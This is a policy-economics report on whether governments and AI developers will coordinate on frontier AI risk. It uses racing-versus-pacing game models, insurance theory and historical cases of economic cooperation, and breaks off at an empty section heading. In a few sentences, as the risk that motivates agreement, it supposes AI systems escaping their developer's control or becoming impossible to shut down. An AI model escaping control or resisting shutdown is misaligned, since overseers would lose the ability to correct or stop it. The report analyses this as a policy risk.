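# When Governments and AI Companies Cooperate on Frontier AI Risk, and What Precautions Taken Alone Can Do

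## The question and the terms it needs

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A few companies, called developers in this report, train these models, and people in many countries use them, so the failure or misuse of one model can cause harm far from the company that trained it. Governments and developers can address this risk together, by agreeing on what each will do, or separately, each taking its own precautions and hoping these are enough.

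Governments may find it easiest to agree on AI safety only after an agreement would have done the most good. An agreement imposes burdens from the first day, such as slowing a product, admitting inspectors, or sharing secrets with a competitor, but the disaster it prevents may be years away. While the danger looks remote, a government has little reason to accept those burdens and good reason to wait and see whether others accept them first. Once the danger is close, governments may settle in a week an agreement that looked hopeless a year earlier, but by then it may be useless. Negotiators cannot recall a model that thieves have already copied, and a rule on testing does nothing about a system that has already escaped its developer's control. A warning shot, meaning an event short of catastrophe that makes a larger future danger plain, could alarm governments early enough for them to act,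 but nobody can count on getting one.

### Who could coordinate, and on what

Policy coordination means that governments or developers change what they do because others agree to change too. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) uses "coordination" more broadly, for parties that endorse common goals and then pursue them in parallel, as ministers from 27 countries and the European Union did in the Seoul Ministerial Statement of 2024. It uses "collaboration" for work that parties do jointly, such as the shared testing exercise run by the American and British AI Safety Institutes, government bodies that test AI models. A statement that leaves everyone doing what they would have done anyway does not meet the first, stricter definition of policy coordination.

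Governments can cooperate with other governments, developers with other developers, and a government with the developers in its own country. Bucknall and colleagues explain that rival states have cooperated on sensitive technology because some risks cross borders and no state can manage them alone, or because a project such as the International Space Station costs too much for one country. Rival states have also cooperated to make each other more predictable. Members of the Open Skies Treaty, for example, let one another fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over their territory. Companies have different reasons, such as supply chains and markets, and may want compatible products regardless of relations between their governments.

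The possible subjects of agreement range from minor commitments to very demanding ones. Notifying others of incidents has few drawbacks beyond embarrassment and some exposure of weak points. The United States announced a channel with China for this in September 2026. Sharing safety research risks more, because the research can give away an advantage. For example, reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model on people's ratings of its answers, is a safety technique that also improves performance. Tests of whether a model could help someone build a nuclear or biological weapon draw on information that states keep secret. Common standards, such as compulsory safety tests, restrict what a developer may release and when, and each party needs some way to check on the others.

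Slowing development is the most expensive precaution. People usually contrast racing, or developing AI at full speed, with pacing, or holding development to the speed at which safety advances. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the developer Anthropic, called for pacing the frontier. Other heads of American AI companies, including Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk, soon backed the idea, and more than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to build the necessary tools. Critics warned that government intervention could mainly protect the companies already in the lead. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) recount these events in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* and identify a more basic obstacle, which is that each company may believe a rival will press ahead if it slows down.

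### Two kinds of game

How serious that obstacle is depends on what a company or a state would do if it could be sure its rival had slowed down. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on others' choices, has two standard answers.

In a prisoners' dilemma, each side gains by defecting (refusing to cooperate with the other), whatever the other does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) describes a prosecutor who offers each of two prisoners, held in separate cells, a deal for confessing. Each is better off confessing whether or not the other does, yet both would do better if both kept silent than if both confessed.

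In a coordination game, each side does best by cooperating if it expects the other to cooperate. The version that matters most for safety is the stag hunt. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* describes two hunters who lose sight of each other. Either can catch a hare alone, but they can catch a deer only together. Each would rather have a share of the deer but worries about waiting for it while the other goes after a hare.

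In *Against racing to AGI*, the philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) set out both games for two rivals, A and B, who could race to artificial general intelligence (AGI). They define AGI as AI at least as proficient as the most competent humans in every cognitive domain. In each pair below, A's payoff comes first. Higher payoffs are better, and their ranking matters more than their size.

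| What the two sides do | Prisoners' dilemma | Coordination game |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3, 3 | 5, 5 |
| A races, B holds back | 4, 0 | 3, 0 |
| A holds back, B races | 0, 4 | 0, 3 |
| Both race | 2, 2 | 1, 1 |

In the prisoners' dilemma, if B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 0 by holding back. A does better by racing in both cases, and B faces the same payoffs, so both race and get 2 each when they could have had 3. In the coordination game, A still does better by racing if B races, but if B holds back, A gets 5 by holding back too and only 3 by racing. An outcome is stable, and is called a Nash equilibrium, when neither side can gain by changing course alone. The prisoners' dilemma has one, in which both sides race. This coordination game also has a second, in which both hold back, and which of the two they reach depends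 on what each side expects the other to do.

Whether A does better by holding back depends on how much it trusts B to do the same. Let p be A's estimate of the probability that B holds back. With these payoffs, A can expect 5p from holding back and 3p + (1 − p) from racing, so holding back is better when p is above one third. If the payoff from racing alone were 4.5 instead of 3, p would have to be above two thirds. The payoffs are only illustrative, but they show how two parties who both want restraint can still end up in a race when the payoff from racing alone is high and trust is low.

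The remedies also differ. Verification, which gives each side information about whether the other is keeping its word, can be enough in a coordination game. It doesn't change the outcome of a single-round prisoners' dilemma, because each side would race even if it were certain its rival had stopped. The parties in that game need enforcement, a penalty that makes racing less attractive. Repetition can help too, because rivals who meet again can punish an earlier defection if they have detected it. The response window is the time a party has to detect and answer a rival's secret advance before that advance becomes decisive.

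People disagree about which game frontier AI resembles. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think people who call for racing have a prisoners' dilemma in mind, and they argue for a coordination game instead by changing three payoffs. They lower the payoff of a mutual race from 2 to 1, because racing makes catastrophe more likely for everyone. They lower the payoff of racing alone from 4 to 3, because a lead in AI may not let the leader dominate the others. They raise the payoff of mutual restraint from 3 to 5 to reflect the gains from working together. Lowering the payoff of a mutual race does not end the dilemma by itself, because racing alone would still have a payoff of 4, against 3 for mutual restraint. The main question is whether a sole winner would gain more than it would have under mutual restraint.

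Different subjects of agreement may also be different games. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of test scenarios for AI models, treats capability races as a prisoners' dilemma, the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt, and standard-setting as a milder coordination problem. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) describes a problem close to the last of these, in which two friends prefer different coffee shops but would each rather sit together than alone, so either shop is acceptable once both are there.

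### Common shocks, tail events and hazard rates

A tail event is an event of low probability and very large loss. A common shock is a harmful event that hits several countries at about the same time. An event can be either without being the other. A faulty update to a popular model might stop offices in forty countries for an afternoon, which would be a common shock but not a tail event. If an AI system wrecked one country's power grid, that could be a tail event for that country even if its neighbors kept their power.

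The correlation of incidents is how far an incident in one country raises the chance of one in another. Suppose two countries each face a one-in-ten chance of a serious incident in a given year. If the incidents are independent, the chance that both countries have one in the same year is one in a hundred. If the same fault always affects both, that chance is one in ten. Each country's own risk is the same in both cases, but in the second, neither country is left unharmed to help the other, and both governments face the same emergency at the same time.

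The hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that a disaster happens, given that it has not happened yet. If the rate is a constant λ, the chance of avoiding disaster for t years is e^(−λt), so a rate of 2 per cent a year means about an 18 per cent chance of disaster within ten years and 33 per cent within twenty. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the rate varies with how far the most capable AI system is ahead of safety, and is zero while safety keeps up. Once AI systems have moved ahead, a pause does not immediately bring the rate back to zero, because the dangerous systems already exist and safety needs time to catch up.

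### Self-protection and self-insurance

A unilateral precaution is a safety measure that a party takes without waiting for others. The standard way to sort such measures comes from *Market Insurance, Self-Insurance, and Self-Protection* (Ehrlich and Becker, 1972). Self-protection lowers the probability that the party suffers a loss, and self-insurance lowers the size of that loss if it occurs.

A stronger lock on the front door is self-protection, because it makes a burglar less likely to get in but doesn't reduce what he takes if he does. A sprinkler system is self-insurance, since it limits the damage from a fire but doesn't stop one from starting. *Prevention and precaution*, by Courbage, Rey and Treich, gives both examples and adds that good brakes are both kinds of measure, making a crash less likely and less violent. In AI, a developer uses self-protection when it guards its model weights,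 the numbers that make up a trained model, against theft. A hospital that schedules operations with AI uses self-insurance when it keeps staff who can still schedule them by hand, which doesn't make the system less likely to fail but means fewer patients suffer if it does.

A party with wealth w that faces a loss L with probability p has an expected utility of p·u(w − L) + (1 − p)·u(w), where u is the value it places on what it has left. Self-protection lowers p and self-insurance lowers L, and the party pays for either one whether or not the loss occurs. If the loss occurs despite self-protection, the party is slightly worse off than if it had done nothing, whereas self-insurance makes the loss smaller. In the basic model, a more risk-averse party therefore always buys more self-insurance but does not always buy more self-protection. Courbage and colleagues trace this result to Dionne and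 Eeckhoudt's 1985 work.

Countries face the same choice, usually without an insurer. In *National Adversity*, Ihori and McGuire (2008) imagine an island that floods every other year. Six-foot dikes reduce the floods to one year in six, and fifteen-foot dikes to one in eleven. The island can also store food for the flood year. Without dikes, it must save the whole stock in one dry year, but with six-foot dikes it can spread the saving over five. Building dikes, which is self-protection, therefore makes it easier to store food, which is self-insurance.

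With frontier AI, a developer may be harmed by somebody else's model. In an invented example, two developers each have an independent 5 per cent chance in a given year of causing a disaster that ruins both. The chance of at least one disaster that year is 9.75 per cent. If one developer halves its own risk, the total falls to about 7.4 per cent, and if it removes its own risk entirely, 5 per cent remains. If both halve their risk, the total falls to about 4.9 per cent, slightly lower than if one developer had removed its risk entirely.

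Helping a rival can therefore be a form of self-protection. Bucknall and colleagues report that in the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonation. An accident with a Soviet warhead could have started a war, so securing Soviet warheads also protected Americans.

### Two claims to test

*International Coordination and Precautionary Policies* (Aizenman, 2015), a paper on international finance after the 2008 crisis, makes two claims that can be applied to frontier AI. The first is that governments cooperate mainly under "imminent and correlated threats", when the hazard rate is high and a very large loss would strike many of them together. The second is that when governments do not cooperate, precautions taken alone are a second-best substitute. Economists use "second-best" to mean the best achievable result when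 something blocks the ideal one.

Either claim could be wrong for AI. The claim about timing would be less convincing if rivals reached agreements in calm times, or if governments acted separately in a shared emergency. The claim about precautions could fail if one country or company protects itself so well that an agreement would add little, if precautions do less than they seem to, or if a government that feels safe behind its own defences stops negotiating. The word "substitute" is also open to doubt, because a safety test that one developer designs for itself may become the first draft of a common standard.

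Theory can show which behaviour follows from which assumptions. Laboratory experiments can show whether people behave that way when the stakes are small and the rules are clear. *Economic Games* (Milinski, 2026) describes experiments of this kind, in which people play games that set individual interest against group interest. Incident data can show how often AI harms have struck several countries together so far. Case histories can show what governments did under real pressure, though the cases are few and none is quite like AI.

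## Economic theory: why governments coordinate in crises and insure themselves the rest of the time

Central banks and finance ministries make decisions on interest rates, budgets and exchange rates that affect people in other countries. In many economic models, governments would do better by making these decisions together, but they rarely do. In a 2016 journal article, Aizenman explains this by comparing the costs and benefits of cooperation. In his account, the costs are much the same in calm years and in crises, while the benefits are small in calm years and very large in a crisis.

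### Small gains in calm times

A government that sets its policy alone ignores the policy's effects on other countries, which economists call spillovers. Aizenman estimates that taking spillovers into account gains about 0.5 to 1 per cent of GDP in normal times. He likens this gain to Harberger's triangle, a measure of the loss from a small distortion in a market.

An invented example shows why the triangle is small. Suppose a good costs 20 a unit to make, and at any price P buyers want 100 − P units. At a price of 20 they buy 80 units, and their total gain, the difference between what the units are worth to them and what they pay, is ½ × 80 × 80 = 3,200. A tax of 8 a unit raises the price to 28, and they buy 72 units. The government keeps the tax money, so the only loss is the gain on the eight units buyers no longer buy. They valued those eight least, so the loss is just ½ × 8 × 8 = 32,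 or 1 per cent of the total gain. Closing the market would destroy all 3,200, which economists call the Marshallian surplus. In Aizenman's argument, the loss from not coordinating in a normal year is like the 32, and the loss from a financial collapse is like the 3,200.

A gain of 1 per cent of GDP is still a lot of money, but coordination also shifts income between groups. Aizenman notes that these shifts may be larger than the gain, so a government may have to overcome opposition from its own citizens to achieve a modest improvement.

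Formal models support this half of the argument fairly well. More than a decade earlier, Obstfeld and Rogoff concluded in *Global Implications of Self-Oriented National Monetary Rules* that when central banks in closely linked economies each design rules for their own country, the loss is minor compared with what sensible national policy achieves by itself, unless people are extremely averse to risk. The half about crises has less support. Engel's (2015) survey, *International Coordination of Central Bank Policy*, found that most models dealt with changes in productivity or in firms' costs. Economists had hardly begun to measure the gains from cooperation when the shock comes from the financial system, which is the case Aizenman cares about most.

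### What an imminent threat changes

Aizenman presents the comparison as a diagram, with the depth of cooperation on the horizontal axis. One curve shows the marginal cost, or the cost of each further step of cooperation. A second shows the marginal benefit in normal times, and it lies below the cost curve everywhere, so even the first step isn't worth taking. A third shows the marginal benefit after a severe shock. It starts far above the cost curve and falls until the two cross, and governments cooperate up to that point. Their net gain is the area between the cost curve and this third curve, up to the crossing.

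He then adds a fixed cost of leaving the status quo. Officials who see nothing clearly broken prefer to leave things alone, because changing policy can hurt them politically even if it works. They may also delay, betting that the trouble will pass. Governments then cooperate only when the whole area between the curves exceeds this fixed cost, so a moderate threat may produce no cooperation.

Suppose that a collapse would cost a country 10 per cent of its GDP and that cooperating costs it 1.5 per cent. Cooperation then saves more than it costs, on average, only if it lowers the probability of collapse by more than 15 percentage points, because 15 per cent of 10 per cent is 1.5 per cent. A fixed cost of another 0.5 per cent of GDP raises this threshold to 20 points. If the collapse would cost 20 per cent of GDP, both thresholds fall by half.

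This is why the threat has to be imminent. A country with a 5 per cent probability of collapse can't lower it by 15 points, and removing the danger entirely would save only 0.5 per cent of GDP. The threat also has to be shared. If only one country is in danger and its neighbor would lose 2 per cent of GDP if that country collapsed, lowering the probability of collapse by 50 points saves the neighbor only 1 per cent. The neighbor will refuse to spend 1.5 per cent unless the endangered country pays part of it.

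A weakness of this result is that it depends on how far ahead governments look. A 5 per cent chance of collapse every year adds up to about 40 per cent over ten years. If a single payment of 1.5 per cent of GDP removed the danger for good, it would prevent expected losses of about 4 per cent of GDP over the decade, and a patient government would pay in the first calm year. If cooperation costs 1.5 per cent every year, the same government would prevent expected losses of only 0.5 per cent a year, so it refuses. Aizenman's theory therefore fits recurring burdens, or impatient governments, better than it fits measures with a high initial cost and a low running cost. In AI, pacing is closer to a recurring burden because it holds back products year after year, while a channel for reporting incidents is closer to a measure whose cost is mostly initial.

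### Cooperation before the crisis

Aizenman would still make cooperation before a crisis a priority for central banks and international financial institutions, because it could lower the probability of a disaster and limit each country's exposure when one comes. For example, governments could agree on emergency credit lines or on limits on how much banks can borrow.

He gives two reasons why they seldom manage it. First, a government that can count on rescue may take greater risks, which economists call moral hazard, so its partners hesitate to promise help. Second, officials who pay for prevention have trouble showing that it worked, because nobody can list the crises that didn't happen.

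For AI, the timing could be worse than in Aizenman's diagram, because his crisis curve is high only if cooperation can still prevent the loss. A central bank can save a failing bank by lending to it at the last moment, but an AI agreement made that late might achieve little. Suppose the loss is again 10 per cent of GDP and its probability will reach 40 per cent. If an early agreement could reduce that probability to 5 per cent and a late one only to 30 per cent, the early agreement is worth 3.5 per cent of GDP and the late one 1 per cent. At a cost of 1.5 per cent of GDP, the late agreement isn't worth signing, even though everybody is frightened by then. The theft of model weights may be such a case, because no agreement can recall them.

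### Who pays, and what to ask for

Governments may agree that they must act and still spend years arguing over who bears the cost. *Why Are Stabilizations Delayed?* (Alesina and Drazen, 1989) models this as a war of attrition, a contest in which each side is harmed while it holds out and the first to give up loses the prize. In the model, two groups within one country face a growing deficit that will have to be closed with higher taxes, and each wants the other to pay the larger share. Until one gives in, both suffer from inflation and other damaging ways of financing the deficit. Each group knows how much the delay hurts it but can only guess how much it hurts the other.

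A group keeps waiting as long as the chance that the other group will concede soon, multiplied by the gain if it does, exceeds the loss from waiting. If a group loses 2 for each month it waits and would gain 40 from the better terms, waiting another month is worthwhile while the chance that the other group concedes in that month is above 5 per cent. As time passes without a concession, each group learns that the other is tougher than it had hoped, until one of them concedes.

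Alesina and Drazen showed that agreement comes sooner when delay becomes more costly, which agrees with Aizenman, and later when the burden is divided more unequally. With an equal split, it comes at once. An equal split may be especially hard to find in AI, because in a pause of equal length the leading developer would lose its head start and the others might be left permanently behind. Alesina and Drazen also showed that a settlement needs no new shock, because accumulated costs can make an old proposal acceptable. Raymond Poincaré's successful French programme of 1926, for example, was much like the one he had tried in 1924. Using a large sample of countries, *Who Adjusts and When?* (Alesina, Ardagna and Trebbi, 2006) found that governments were more likely to stabilize deficits and inflation in times of crisis. Domestic politics also mattered, as stabilization was more likely when a new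 government had just taken office, when the governing party had a large majority, and when the executive faced fewer constraints.

Sometimes governments don't know what to ask of each other. Frankel (1988), in *Obstacles to International Macroeconomic Policy Coordination*, divided coordination into three stages. Each country decides what it wants from the others, then they bargain over the terms, and then they enforce the result. Most economists had studied the last two stages, but Frankel argued that the first might be the more serious obstacle, because governments often can't tell whether a foreign policy helps or harms them. If they are wrong, coordination can leave everybody worse off. He also found that the gains from coordination, where they exist, are usually much smaller than what a country could gain alone by understanding its own economy better.

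Governments can disagree about what cooperation requires, as American and German officials did over government spending. According to Frankel's *International Coordination*, American officials believed in the recessions of the 1970s and 2009 that extra spending in one country raised demand in all of them, but that each country held back in the hope that others would spend first. They therefore wanted countries to agree to spend more. German officials wanted an agreement to spend less, because other countries might have to rescue a government that had borrowed too much. American officials saw Germany's refusal to spend more as free riding, while German officials thought Germany was the only country obeying the rules. Germany accepted a joint expansion at the Bonn summit of 1978, but regretted it when inflation proved to be the larger problem.

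Governments could disagree about AI in the same way, with each sincerely calling for cooperation but asking for incompatible things. A government that expects AI systems to escape human control will see a rival's progress as a danger to everyone, including the rival. One that mainly fears losing a military advantage will see the same progress as a danger only to itself, and may suspect that any proposal to slow down is meant to hold it back.

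Eichengreen (2013), in *International Policy Coordination*, drew on the historical record to propose four conditions under which economic cooperation is most likely. The first is that the subject is technical, because specialists with similar training can often agree on a diagnosis and attract less political attention. The second is that institutions and precedents already exist, so governments don't have to invent a procedure each time. The third is that governments are trying to preserve an arrangement they have already invested in rather than create a new one. The fourth is that they are generally on reasonably good terms. In 1867, delegates from twenty states met in Paris and agreed to move to a gold standard, but the Franco-Prussian War interrupted the effort three years later.

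Eichengreen agrees with Aizenman that crises matter. They make it obvious that countries depend on each other, and they threaten arrangements that benefit powerful groups. But in his account, governments in a crisis mostly defend existing arrangements, such as a system of exchange rates or open trade. If this holds for AI, governments facing a severe incident would have much less to defend and would have to build institutions in a hurry. Technical work is more promising by his criteria, since specialists could agree on how to test a model or report a fault before their governments agree on anything larger.

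Trade is the clearest exception to the idea that governments cooperate only when they are frightened. Posner and Sykes (2012), in *International Law and the Limits of Macroeconomic Cooperation*, contrast it with monetary and budget policy, where cooperation has a much poorer record. When governments founded the postwar trade system in 1947, developed countries charged an average tariff of about 40 per cent on the imports they taxed. By 2012 the average was 5 per cent or less. The system was founded soon after a depression and a world war, which fits Aizenman's theory, but most of the reductions came in later rounds of negotiation over several decades. Posner and Sykes argue that cooperation on trade succeeded because economists largely agree that lower tariffs are beneficial, a tariff is easy to write into a rule, and a country that breaks the rule can expect its partners to answer in kind.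 Aizenman's claim is therefore safer if limited to deep cooperation on vague and disputed matters than if applied to all cooperation between governments.

### When high stakes break agreements

An agreement between governments lasts only if each prefers keeping it to breaking it, because there is no world government to enforce it. Rivals that expect to deal with each other again can enforce it themselves by punishing any government that cheats. A crisis can undermine this mechanism, which is the most serious theoretical objection to Aizenman's account.

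In the prisoners' dilemma from the previous section, each side gets 3 if both hold back, 2 if both race, and 4 if it races alone. Suppose the two sides agree to hold back and play repeatedly, with a probability q of another round after each one. If one side cheats, both race in every later round. The cheater then gains 1 in the current round and loses 1 in each later one. The expected number of later rounds is q/(1 − q), so each side does at least as well by keeping the agreement if q is at least one half.

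If the stakes rise for a single round, so that cheating brings 5 extra instead of 1, and later rounds stay the same, the agreement holds only if q is at least five sixths. Two rivals who put the chance of another round at 70 per cent would keep an ordinary agreement but break this one. If they also begin to doubt that there will be a later round, because the winner of this one may dominate for good, q falls. If it falls to 40 per cent, they would break even the ordinary agreement.

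Rotemberg and Saloner (1986), in *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Price Wars during Booms*, applied this reasoning to companies that tacitly keep prices high. In their model, the temptation to undercut is often greatest when demand is strong. An earlier version, Rotemberg and Saloner (1984), *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Business Cycles and Price Wars During Booms*, explains why. A company that slightly undercuts its rivals takes the whole market today but earns lower profits later. The immediate gain grows with current demand, while the later loss depends on average future demand.

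For example, suppose there are two companies, and one that undercuts the other would lose 30 as punishment. In a normal year each earns 20, and undercutting would bring almost 20 more, which isn't worth losing 30. In a boom each could earn 50, and undercutting would bring almost 50 more, enough to outweigh the punishment. The companies can still prevent a price war by lowering their prices until each earns only 30, so cooperation weakens in the boom but need not collapse. Rotemberg and Saloner found support for this theory in the behaviour of American railroads in the 1880s, carmakers in the 1950s and cement prices. If rival AI developers behaved the same way, they might replace a strict agreement to slow down with a looser one just as a breakthrough became achievable.

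Aizenman's argument and Rotemberg and Saloner's can both be right. Rotemberg and Saloner consider a boom, which raises the prize for cheating, while Aizenman considers a crisis, which raises the damage from failing to cooperate, including for the cheater. Suppose that in the prisoners' dilemma above, where holding back against a racer brings 0, any racing now lowers each side's payoff by 2. Racing alone then brings 2, less than the 3 from mutual restraint, and the dilemma becomes a coordination game in which each side holds back if it is more than two thirds sure that the other will. If the crisis also raises the prize for racing alone by 2, racing alone brings 4 again and the dilemma returns. With frontier AI, the damage and the prize could grow together, because everyone may want to own the same system that frightens them.

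When states expect to deal with each other for a long time, an agreement is easier to enforce but can be harder to reach. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, pointed out that in most negotiations, states first bargain over which of several possible deals to sign, and then each has to keep the others from breaking it. If a deal will last for decades, its terms matter more, so each side has more reason to hold out for better ones.

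In Fearon's model the bargaining is again a war of attrition. The better deal is worth 1 more per year to whichever side gets it, the two sides lose c₁ and c₂ each year without a deal, and both discount the future at a rate r. In a simple case, if neither side gives in at once, the average delay is 1 / (r(c₁ + c₂)) years. If each side loses 5 a year and r is 10 per cent, the delay averages one year. If r is 5 per cent, meaning that both sides care more about the future, it averages two years.

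The formula also supports Aizenman, because a crisis that doubles the harm from having no deal halves the delay. Fearon adds that states settle faster when the gains from cooperating will be brief, as when central banks cooperate to stabilize a currency, because they have less reason to fight over terms that will soon expire. Governments may therefore agree on emergency measures more easily than on permanent rules, even when both address the same danger.

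Fearon's model also suggests that states have no reason to bargain hard over an agreement if they expect that nobody could monitor or enforce it. They may instead sign something vague for political purposes, or discuss how monitoring might one day work. A quick, friendly declaration can therefore mean that the parties don't expect it to bind them. Long disputes over details can be a sign that states expect to be held to what they sign.

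### Self-insurance as a substitute

Aizenman's second claim, based on emerging economies, is that precautions are a second-best substitute for cooperation. These economies are more exposed to financial shocks, and they have built up foreign currency reserves and limited their foreign borrowing. Such precautions can weaken cooperation further.

Suppose each of two countries faces a shock that would cost it 100. The probability of the shock is 0.3 if they act separately and 0.1 if they cooperate, and cooperation costs each country 10. Each can also buy self-insurance for 15, which reduces its loss from 100 to 40 but does not change the probability of the shock.

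| What a country does | Paid in advance | Expected loss | Total expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0.3 × 100 = 30 | 30 |
| Cooperates | 10 | 0.1 × 100 = 10 | 20 |
| Insures itself | 15 | 0.3 × 40 = 12 | 27 |
| Does both | 25 | 0.1 × 40 = 4 | 29 |

Cooperation without insurance is best. But a country that doesn't expect cooperation will insure itself, because that lowers its total cost from 30 to 27. Once insured, it would still have to pay 10 to cooperate, but cooperation would reduce its expected losses by only 8, from 12 to 4, so it refuses an agreement that it would have welcomed earlier. The other country, left without a partner, insures itself as well. Each has acted sensibly given what it expected, but both end up with a cost of 27 instead of 20.

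The same two countries can settle into cooperation or separate defences, depending on which comes first. If they cooperate first, self-insurance would reduce each one's expected loss from 10 to 4, a saving of 6 for a price of 15, so neither would buy it. Under what Posner and Sykes call the participation constraint, a state joins an agreement only if it does better than under its best unilateral alternative, which self-insurance improves.

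Protection also improves a country's bargaining position. In Fearon's model, the state that loses less from having no deal can wait longer, so it tends to get better terms. A government may therefore build more protection than the danger alone would justify. Protection can also delay a deal. In the example with a one-year wait, the average wait rises to two years if both sides reduce their yearly losses from 5 to 2.5.

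Self-insurance discourages cooperation less when it leaves a larger loss. In the table, cooperation lowers the probability of the loss by 0.2 and costs 10, so it is worthwhile if the remaining loss is above 50. Countries would still be willing to cooperate after a precaution that reduced the loss from 100 to 60. Backup systems and trained staff may limit the damage when an AI service fails, and a country that has them may lose interest in joint rules on reliability. They would do much less against an engineered epidemic or an AI system that nobody can shut down. Against such threats, a country could insure itself as well as it can and still have most of its reason to cooperate.

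Frankel also argued that coordinating economic policy is pointless if each government has enough tools to reach its own goals whatever the others do. Central banks may come close to this in normal times, since a country can often offset a change in foreign interest rates by changing its own. A government facing AI risk has fewer such tools, because it can't directly make a foreign developer's model safer.

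### Precautions that make agreement easier

Some precautions have the opposite effect. A party may want to cooperate but hold back only because it fears what happens if the other side cheats. A precaution that limits this harm makes it safer to cooperate first.

The coordination game from the previous section shows when this works. In that game, holding back is the better choice if the other side is more than one third likely to do the same. If a precaution raises the payoff for holding back alone from 0 to 0.5, that threshold falls to one fifth, so holding back requires less trust.

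But if the precaution also raises the payoff of a mutual race from 1 to 1.5, the required chance returns to one third, and the precaution has done nothing for cooperation. If it raises only the payoff of a mutual race, from 1 to 2, the required chance rises to one half. A precaution encourages restraint when it protects a party that holds back alone more than it protects one that races. Good defences against cyberattack might do this for a country that slows its AI development while a rival continues, but a shelter that works equally well whoever is racing would not.

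Monitoring is a more dependable case. In Fearon's model an agreement holds only if each side can discover cheating soon enough. Let a be what a cheat gains per year before the other side responds, z what a party gains per year from an agreement that both keep, and c what it loses per year once the agreement has broken down. The longest delay D in detecting and answering a violation that the agreement can survive is given by

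r × D = ln((a + c) / (a − z)).

If a is 1.5, z and c are both 0.5, and r is 50 per cent, as it might be for leaders who expect to lose office soon, then D is about 17 months. If self-insurance reduces c to 0.1, D falls to about 11 months, because a breakdown does less harm and cheating becomes more tempting. A country that insures itself therefore needs faster monitoring to sustain the same agreement.

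A government can build some of that monitoring without anyone's permission. Better intelligence on foreign data centers, or the technical skill to judge what a rival's newest model can do, protects a country even without a treaty. If this monitoring cuts the time needed to detect a violation from 15 months to 9, which is within the 11-month limit, an agreement that would have failed can hold.

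## Game models of an AI race with a shared risk of disaster

In the games described so far, each side makes one choice per round and the payoffs never change. In a real AI race, the danger grows as AI improves, a developer can speed up or slow down at any moment, and a lead built this year still brings in money next year. Economists have recently built models with these features to find out when developers or governments would slow down voluntarily, and how long a joint pause could last.

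### When profit alone is reason enough to slow down

Fudenberg and Koh imagine two developers that care only about profit. Each chooses a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (full speed) and can change it at any time. A safety threshold, which represents the most capable model people know how to handle, rises at a fixed speed g below 1. A disaster is possible only while the more capable developer is above the threshold, and it would permanently end both developers' profits.

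Until then, a developer with capability A whose rival has capability B earns profits of e^(αA − βB), so its own progress raises its profits and its rival's progress lowers them. Since α is larger than β, both earn more when they advance at the same pace. Both discount future profits at rate r.

Suppose α = 2, β = 1, r = 3 and g = 0.5, and the hazard rate is a constant λ whenever capability is above the threshold. The model has no fixed unit of time, so let one unit be ten years. If both developers race, their profits then grow by about 10 per cent a year, and a hazard rate of 0.9 means about a 9 per cent chance of disaster each year.

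If both pace, capability rises exactly as fast as safety, there is no risk, and profits grow at g(α − β) = 0.5. For each unit of current profit, the stream of profits is worth 1/(3 − 0.5) = 0.40. If both race, profits grow at α − β = 1 but may stop at any time, so the stream is worth 1/(3 − 1 + λ), which is 0.435 at a hazard rate λ of 0.3 and 0.345 at a hazard rate of 0.9.

| Hazard rate above the threshold | Value if both pace | Value if both race | Stable outcomes |
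|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 (below both cutoffs) | 0.40 | 0.435 | Racing |
| 0.9 (between the cutoffs) | 0.40 | 0.345 | Racing or pacing |
| 1.2 (above both cutoffs) | 0.40 | 0.313 | Pacing |

The lower cutoff, (1 − g)(α − β), is the extra profit growth that both developers get by racing instead of pacing. It equals 0.5 here. When the hazard rate is below this cutoff, the extra growth outweighs the danger. The developers can't sustain pacing permanently, because either one can secure at least the racing value by racing forever, whatever its rival does. Both race and accept that a disaster is then certain to come eventually, because they discount the future so heavily.

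The upper cutoff is (1 − g)α (1 here), the profit growth that a leading developer gives up by slowing down alone. A leader at the threshold avoids the hazard as long as it moves only as fast as safety advances, but it falls further behind where it would have been. When both developers slow down, each gets back (1 − g)β = 0.5 from its rival's slower progress, so joint restraint becomes worthwhile at a lower level of danger than restraint alone.

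Between the cutoffs, a developer's choice depends on what it expects its rival to do. Suppose the hazard rate is 0.9, the leader is level with the threshold, and its rival is 0.1 units of capability behind. If the leader paces, the rival catches up in two years. If the rival then paces as well, pacing is worth 0.370 to the leader per unit of its initial profit. If the rival keeps racing, the leader has to start racing again, and pacing is worth only 0.340. Racing from the start is worth 0.345, so the leader paces if it expects the rival to join in and races otherwise. This is the coordination game from earlier in the report, but here it follows from profits and risks instead of payoffs chosen to produce it.

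At a hazard rate of 1.2, pacing for two years and then racing is worth 0.322 to the leader, compared with 0.313 for racing from the start. The leader does better by slowing down now, even against a rival that will never stop, because two years without danger are worth more to it than its lead. This works only for a developer that is ahead, because if it is level or behind, the racing rival's model is the dangerous one and slowing down makes no one safer.

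Both developers can also keep each other pacing by threatening to race forever after any breach, as in the repeated prisoners' dilemma. Fudenberg and Koh show that if the hazard rate never exceeds the upper cutoff, this threat works whenever pacing is worth more to both than racing.

Pacing also has to begin early enough, because pausing above the threshold doesn't end the danger immediately. With the numbers above and a hazard rate of 0.9, two tied developers would prefer pausing to racing only if safety could catch up in less than about 15 months. If it needed longer, both would race, even though they would have paced if they had started at the threshold.

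In practice the hazard rate would probably rise as capability moved further ahead of safety, so Fudenberg and Koh apply their cutoffs to an effective hazard, the constant rate that would make a race from the threshold worth the same to the developers. Faster safety research, a higher hazard and more patient developers all favour pacing. But if the hazard rises in proportion to the distance above the threshold, racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as capability can.

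### Progress that rivals cannot see

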